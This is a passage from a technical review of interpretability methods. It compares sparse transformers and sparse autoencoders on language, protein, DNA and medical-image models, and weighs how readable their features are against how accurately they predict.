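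The researchers measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network fixed at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on code. One circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections.

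The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement, since many neurons stop being active during training and the software is not yet efficient. But they consider it impossible to close the gap completely, and conclude that sparse networks are "unlikely to ever approach the efficiency of dense networks". Graphics chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for such blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The sparse models' scattered weights don't fit into blocks, and even a chip designed for them would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately.

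Single weights also appear easier to interpret in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe where the removal changed the transformer's predictions. The descriptions held up on new text for 9.6% of the non-zero weights in a sparse model and 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. Most non-zero weights in the sparse model therefore still have no reliable short description.

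### Training with few active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active. They trained five-layer models on short children's stories. In the main model, each multilayer perceptron (MLP) has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token.

To compare how readable the neurons are, researchers had a language model describe each neuron from the examples that activated it most strongly. Using only this description, the language model then had to tell which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Random guessing scores 0.5.

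| Model | Neurons per MLP | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

Having more neurons explains only a little of the gain in readability, as the dense model with the same width shows. The sparse model predicts as well as the smaller dense model but needs eight times as many MLP neurons. Because it must score all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, each of its MLPs does about four times as many multiplications as one in the smaller dense model, even if the software skips the outputs of the rest.

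Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted a formula for the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of MLP neurons divided by 256 and $K$ is the number that can be active. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 at a fixed width raises the loss by about 3%. Making the MLP roughly 2.3 times wider makes up for this. The formula describes very small models of very simple text, so larger models may face a different trade-off.

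These models are also a good test of SAEs because their true sparse code is known. Korznikov and colleagues fitted an SAE with the correct dictionary size and $k$ to the output of one MLP. The average cosine similarity between each true neuron's output direction and the closest SAE feature was only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. An SAE can therefore miss much of a real sparse code, which is another reason not to assume that sparse models in general would lose as much accuracy as an SAE does.

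### Parity bottlenecks

Mack and colleagues placed a sparse bottleneck in front of every MLP in models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They calculated each feature's direction from the binary digits of its index number, using the parity (odd or even) of selected digits, because a learned dictionary for each layer would take up too much memory. The directions are fixed and nearly perpendicular, so the rest of the network has to learn to use them. The model also searches for active features in stages, which avoids scoring the whole dictionary.

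The MLPs receive only the sparse code, so no error node carries missing information, but the attention steps still use dense activations. Mack and colleagues tried putting the bottleneck before attention as well and reached a similar loss, but the features were harder to interpret.

The larger sparse model reached a loss of 2.808 after training on 20 billion tokens. A dense model of the same size reached 2.828 after 3 billion. The sparse model therefore needed 6.7 times as much text, and each token took 1.22 times as long to process, so training took about eight times as much computing time. The same calculation gives about 14 times for the smaller two-stage model. Mack and colleagues report an overall range of 8 to 14 times.

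They also report that the sparse models match or beat the dense ones on standard language tests, but they had stopped training the dense models early to match the sparse models' loss. They conclude that the bottleneck sets no obvious limit on performance, but the comparison doesn't show whether a sparse model could match a dense model trained on all 20 billion tokens.

On a standard benchmark, the parity features predicted better than SAE features in sparse probing but scored worse in automated tests of readability.

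### Equal size, equal activity or equal compute

Each of the three designs can match the loss of some dense model, at a price.

| Design | What is sparse | What it needs to match a dense model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Weights, with as few as 1 in 1,000 non-zero | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Sparse Transformer | MLP neurons, with 8 of 8,192 active | 8 times the MLP neurons and about 4 times the MLP arithmetic |
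| Parity bottleneck | The input to each MLP | 7 to 9 times the text and 8 to 14 times the training compute |

At equal total size, sparsity makes predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that the loss rose as they removed more weights from a model of fixed size, and Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss fell as they allowed more neurons to be active. The parity model was the same size as its dense counterpart but learned much more slowly.

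If the number of active parts is fixed instead, a larger and therefore sparser model does better. According to the Sparse Transformer formula, increasing the number of neurons from 256 to 8,192 while keeping eight active lowers the loss by about 12%. Gao and colleagues improved loss and interpretability by enlarging a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant.

In both studies that estimate the tradeoff, the dense model performs better at equal compute. A biologist with a small pathway network may not mind using ten times as much compute for training, but that increase would be much harder to manage for a large protein or DNA model. The parity design would also need several times more data, and new natural sequences may be harder to obtain than new text.

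### Blood cells and body scans

Medical images provide a test closer to biology. In *CytoSAE* (2025), Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues fitted an SAE to DinoBloom, an image model for blood cells. DinoBloom divides a picture of a cell into small patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers, which the SAE expands into 49,152 features. For each person, Dasdelen and colleagues calculated the average number of patches per cell that activated each feature. A logistic regression on these averages distinguished among healthy donors and patients with four genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia.

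The regression had a weighted F1 of 0.832, about the same as the 0.83 of a deep-learning model from the dataset's original paper. But the deep-learning model is not a matched baseline, and a probe on DinoBloom's dense activations might have scored higher than either. The dataset has only 189 patients, and the sparse score has a spread of 0.044, so a loss of a few hundredths would be hard to detect. The regression also used nearly 3,000 features, far more than a doctor could check for each patient.

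For each of two subtypes, experts reviewed the 50 features that most distinguished it from the other. They judged 32 features specific to one subtype but only 10 specific to the other. Many features that separate the subtypes in the data therefore don't match a sign that experts recognise.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* does include a dense baseline, for recognising anatomy on CT and MRI scans. Sparse codes with only ten features kept 87.8% of the dense model's AUC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3. These percentages, like the higher ones reported earlier for the best codes, understate the loss because guessing alone gives an AUC of 0.5. The table converts them into AUCs and shows in brackets how much of the dense model's advantage over guessing each code keeps.

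| Image model | Dense activations | Best sparse code | Ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.907 | 0.818 (78%) | 0.796 (73%) |
| DINOv3 | 0.912 | 0.848 (85%) | 0.751 (61%) |

Ten features are enough for a rough classifier, but even the best sparse codes reduce AUC by 0.06 to 0.09. The study used more than 900,000 images, so a sparse code probably had little estimation error to reduce.

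As a control, the researchers repeated the analysis on a version of BiomedParse with random weights. The SAEs explained up to 91.5% of the variance in its activations, but the AUC was only 0.61 to 0.65. This confirms that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. The control randomised the image model but not the SAE, so it doesn't test whether a random dictionary would have done as well as the trained one.

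The researchers also ranked 32 SAE settings for each image model by accuracy and by readability, which they measured by whether the images that most activate a feature show the same organs. The most readable setting came 12th in accuracy for BiomedParse and 11th for DINOv3, so choosing the most readable of these SAEs means giving up some accuracy.

Local patterns can recur at many positions in images, as they can in protein sequences. CytoSAE encodes each patch before counting, so it can benefit in the same way as protein probes that encode each amino acid before averaging. The SAEs for body scans encode one vector for the whole image, so they lack this advantage. This may partly explain their loss of accuracy, although sparse features of scGPT, which also come from one vector per cell, identified cell types almost as well as dense activations. Fitting SAEs to DINOv3's image patches and repeating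 the same anatomical tests would show how much the order of encoding and pooling matters.

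## Whether the features that predict are the ones people can read

Researchers who report that sparse features add readability without reducing accuracy usually measure the two on different sets of features. They measure accuracy with a probe that can use the whole dictionary, but readability on only the features that match a known concept, often a minority. A few tests limit prediction to named features. In these tests, accuracy barely drops for properties with well-known causes and drops moderately for others, but only one of the tests uses a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

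### Matching features to a database

An influential readability test for protein features comes from InterPLM, a 2024 preprint by Simon and Zou that later appeared in *Nature Methods*. They trained SAEs on all six layers of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, expanding 320 neurons per layer to 10,240 features. They then compared each feature with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated database that marks binding sites, domains and similar regions along each protein. A feature counts as "on" wherever its activation exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of those positions that carry the annotation, recall is the share of the annotation that the feature finds, and F1 combines them:

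$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The result depends heavily on how researchers count recall. One feature is on at two conserved positions in the central domain of tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision is perfect on the 45 such proteins in the test set. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so counting by amino acid gives a recall of 0.011 and an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou count a domain as found if the feature is on anywhere inside it. By that count, the feature finds all 45 domains, and both recall and F1 rise to 1.

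This rule avoids penalising narrow features, but it makes a high F1 weaker evidence of readability. The feature predicts the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" almost perfectly. However, a person who knew only that label would expect the feature to be on throughout the domain and would be right at about 1% of positions.

Simon and Zou counted a feature as matching a concept only if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. They found up to 2,548 matching features in a layer, covering up to 143 concepts. Ordinary neurons gave at most 46 matches and 15 concepts. Much of the gap between 2,548 and 46 comes from the size of the dictionary, since the matches are 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence that the SAE separates meanings that neurons mix, although the SAE also has 32 times as many units and so more chances to match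 each concept.

In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Onkar Gujral, Mihir Bafna and colleagues at MIT also found sparse features more interpretable than neurons. According to MIT News, they expanded a representation of 480 neurons to about 20,000 nodes and used the language model Claude to describe what each node responds to. Comparing raw counts would again favour the SAE, because it has about 40 times as many nodes as there are neurons.

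### Descriptions and expert judgement

A language model can describe features that match nothing in a database. For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sample of proteins, with the positions and strengths of the activations, and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation strength was 0.72.

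At that correlation, the predictions account for about half of the variance, and half of the features did worse. Claude also predicted only each protein's highest activation, so a description could score well by identifying the right kind of protein even if it was wrong about where in the protein the feature activates. Simon and Zou excluded features that activated strongly on too few proteins, and those features may be harder to describe. Description quality was almost unrelated to how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot (a correlation of 0.11), so a feature without a database match can still be readable.

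Experts can catch mistakes that automatic scores miss, including mistakes in the database. One InterPLM feature marks a conserved position in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions. The feature activated on a protein that has no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, which counts as a false positive, but InterPro, another database, lists the motif. Experts can also reject features that separate groups in the data, as they did with many of the blood-cell features in CytoSAE. However, they have time to check only a small part of a dictionary.

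### How many features have no name

The share of unnamed features ranges from none to nearly all, depending on the standard for counting a feature as named. GPT-5 wrote a description for each of the 16,384 features in the ESMC SAE that Hu and colleagues used. These descriptions are hypotheses until someone tests them on new proteins.

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) compared features of the smallest ESM-2 model with database labels, sequence motifs, position in the protein and local shape. For shape, they trained a classifier to predict where each feature is active from 44 numbers that describe the surrounding backbone and amino acids. In the three layers they report, 87% to 95% of the features could be predicted better than chance from at least one kind of annotation.

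Beating chance is a weak test here because features are on at about 1% of positions, so random guessing gives an area under the precision–recall curve of about 0.01. A modest improvement on that can be statistically significant. Among the features significantly related to shape, 82% to 95% had an area below 0.3 on held-out proteins.

| Standard | Model | Features that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A language model has written a description | ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 100% |
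| Some annotation predicts the feature better than chance | ESM-2, 8 million | 87% to 95% |
| F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot concept | ESM-2, 8 million | Up to 25% |
| Local shape predicts the feature with an area above 0.3 | ESM-2, 8 million | 4% to 17% |

Simon and Zou say that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features. Their method counts pairs of features and concepts, so the figure of 2,548 may include some features more than once. By either figure, at least three quarters of the features have no good match in Swiss-Prot. Even a feature strongly related to local shape isn't readable until someone puts the classifier's 44 inputs into words.

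### Predicting from named features alone

Most of the protein probes described earlier could use every feature in the dictionary, and some of the features they relied on have no known meaning. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* reports predictive features without known functional associations and suggests they may reflect unknown mechanisms. Removing such features from a probe could reduce its accuracy.

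If all features were independent and equally informative, and biologists had named a random 20% of them, a probe limited to the named features would explain a fifth of the variance that the full probe explains. A correlation of 0.60 would then fall to 0.27. The true loss of accuracy is probably smaller, because real features overlap and biologists tend to name important patterns first.

The closest test in proteins uses hand-picked properties instead of SAE features. Van Eck and colleagues trained their PLM-eXplain adapter to take ESM-2's embedding of each amino acid and estimate 34 named properties, including the amino acid's identity, its exposure to water and whether it sits in a helix. They tested the full adapter, which includes an unnamed residual, and the 34 properties alone. They also tested a version that rounded multi-class properties, such as the type of local structure, to the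 most likely class. The table gives AUCs for the 35-million-parameter ESM-2.

| Task | Classifier | Full embedding | 34 named properties | Rounded properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumping together | Boosted trees on averages | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Clumping together | Convolutional network | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Association with vesicles | Boosted trees on averages | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Association with vesicles | Convolutional network | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
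| Helices that cross a membrane | Boosted trees on averages | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Helices that cross a membrane | Convolutional network | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The named properties were enough for clumping and membrane helices, both of which depend strongly on how water-repelling the amino acids are. For vesicles, the properties kept 82% to 86% of the full embedding's advantage over guessing. Van Eck and colleagues point out that chemical modifications of the protein are known to matter for vesicles but aren't among the 34 properties, so a longer list might recover some of the loss. Rounding lowered the AUC by at most 0.02, which suggests that the named units' performance didn't depend much on leakage.

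The 34 properties include the identity of every amino acid, so the convolutional network still has the whole sequence and lacks only some of what ESM-2 has learned about it. The boosted trees are a stricter test because they receive only averages over the protein.

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tests a single named SAE feature from the DNA model Evo 2. A prophage is viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. Evo 2's developers had already linked the feature to prophages, so choosing it didn't require the benchmark's test data. A clustering step turned the feature's activations into predicted regions, which reached an average Matthews correlation (1 is perfect and 0 is guessing) of 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network trained on Evo 2's representations.

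One feature kept about 94% of the network's score. In some genomes it activated cleanly within prophages, but in others its signal was noisy or it responded to other regions. This inconsistency makes "prophage" an unreliable description of the feature and also limits the feature's accuracy.

Most properties don't have one dominant feature. In the enzyme benchmark of Hu and colleagues, the most informative feature for hydrolases describes the catalytic triad, three amino acids that many of these enzymes use to break bonds. Its mutual information with enzyme class was 0.025. Since 1,100 of the 4,868 enzymes are hydrolases, knowing this feature removes no more than about 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The best feature for translocases, which move substances across membranes, removes at most about a fifth of the corresponding uncertainty. These features make biochemical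 sense, but the probe's accuracy comes from many features together.

A readable feature may also predict a property without explaining it. *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that many ESM-2 features are highly active only on specific protein families. If a family comes from heat-loving bacteria, a feature for that family will help predict heat stability without showing which parts of the protein make it stable.

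The protein studies discussed here don't report how a probe's accuracy changes as it gains features that passed a readability test. ProtoMech comes closest, since a small part of its dictionary gave most of the full score, but Tsui and colleagues selected features by their influence on the prediction rather than by readability. The researchers who limited text probes to 1, 20 or 100 features didn't select for readability either.

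Researchers could run the missing experiment on ESMC. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* offers agent-written descriptions of about 16,000 features, and Hu and colleagues note that Biohub has published these features' activations for 6.8 billion proteins. Researchers could score each description on new proteins, fit probes using only features whose descriptions score above a threshold, and compare them with probes fit on the same number of features chosen either at random or for predictive value. The difference in accuracy between probes on the readable features and probes on the most predictive ones would measure the accuracy lost by requiring readable features, separately from the accuracy lost by using fewer features.

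Some uses don't require the whole probe to be readable. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, and that the negative results on text mostly come from tasks where researchers already knew the concept they wanted. A biologist looking for a new cause of heat stability might need to understand only the few features that best predict it. An unnamed predictive feature is a lead, but it doesn't explain the prediction until somebody works out what it means.

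### Readable features from networks that have learned nothing

A feature can be readable without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) that SAEs trained on language models with random weights produced features that scored about as well on automated readability tests as features from trained models. This suggests that these tests partly measure patterns in the text itself.

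Simon and Zou ran a similar control for proteins by shuffling the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and training new SAEs. No feature of the shuffled model matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches to domains and binding sites depend on what ESM-2 learned. Simon and Zou trained fewer SAEs on the shuffled model, but that can't plausibly explain a drop from thousands of matches to none.

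However, hundreds of features in the shuffled model still responded strongly to individual amino acids. A network with shuffled weights receives a different input for each amino acid, and an SAE can recover that difference. This weakens the evidence from predicting melting temperature, where many of the most influential features in ESM-2's middle layers recognised single amino acids. Those features are readable and predictive, but an untrained network might have supplied similar ones. Fitting the same probe to an SAE on a shuffled model would show how much of the accuracy depends on training.

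A different control randomises the SAE and keeps the trained model. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs did as well as trained ones on sparse probing, so good prediction from an SAE's features is weak evidence that the SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if their random starting weights differ. This would undermine explanations based on single features, since another training run might give a different explanation for the same prediction.

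Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that features are more stable than this suggests. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that represent texts as vectors. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, pairs of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, the baseline, most pairs shared no features and none shared more than 15%.

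Their theory is that a small dictionary learns the most common concepts and a larger one adds rarer ones, as long as the number of active features suits the data. If the same holds for proteins, features for common patterns such as helices should appear across dictionaries, while those for rare enzyme functions should depend on the dictionary and the training proteins. But these results come from text, and 30% of the features in the smaller dictionary still had no match in at least one larger dictionary.

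Broad features can also split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Setlur and colleagues found four features with the same InterPro label, for a domain found in histidine kinases and related proteins, that were active in different parts of the domain, so the label alone would not distinguish them. Peng and colleagues found that splitting sometimes reverses on text, with a broad feature disappearing at intermediate dictionary sizes and returning at larger ones. In the three hierarchies they tested (word prefixes, places and species), the SAEs recovered every level best with one of the two largest dictionaries.

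Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature remains but no longer activates in some cases where it should. Suppose one feature marks metal-binding sites and another marks zinc fingers, which all bind metal. Activating both at a zinc finger uses two of the $k$ active features. The SAE can use only one by adding the metal-binding direction to the zinc-finger feature and leaving the general feature off. If zinc fingers make up 40% of metal-binding sites, the general feature's recall falls from 1 to 0.6 and its F1 from 1 to 0.75, even if its precision stays at 1.

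A probe that uses the whole dictionary can add the two features together and lose nothing, but one limited to the feature named "metal binding" misses 40% of the sites. Absorption can therefore make the limited probe less accurate even when the SAE has kept all the relevant information.

Requiring features to recur between training runs can also reduce accuracy slightly, as it did in the splicing study by Sudarshan and colleagues.

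### Readability and usefulness across 90 SAEs

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more readable SAEs are also more useful, which would let researchers choose an SAE by its readability. They compared 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured readability by having a language model describe features and predict which new texts activate them. They measured usefulness by steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the model's output towards a concept. Another language model judged whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent.

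Kendall's rank correlation between the readability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more readable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active features (0.54) and slightly negative among those with about 520 (−0.22). When the researchers compared SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, with an interval that included zero, so differences in sparsity may explain part of the overall correlation.

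Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between readability and usefulness fell to about zero. One likely reason is that readability depends on what activates a feature, while steering depends on what the feature does to the output.

Prediction and readability both depend on the inputs that activate a feature, so they might be more closely related than steering and readability are. They can still diverge, as they did for the SAEs on body scans and the parity features of Mack and colleagues. Researchers could run the same pairwise analysis for proteins on Biohub's 90 SAEs for ESMC, with probe accuracy in place of steering, but they would first need to score the readability of each SAE's features.
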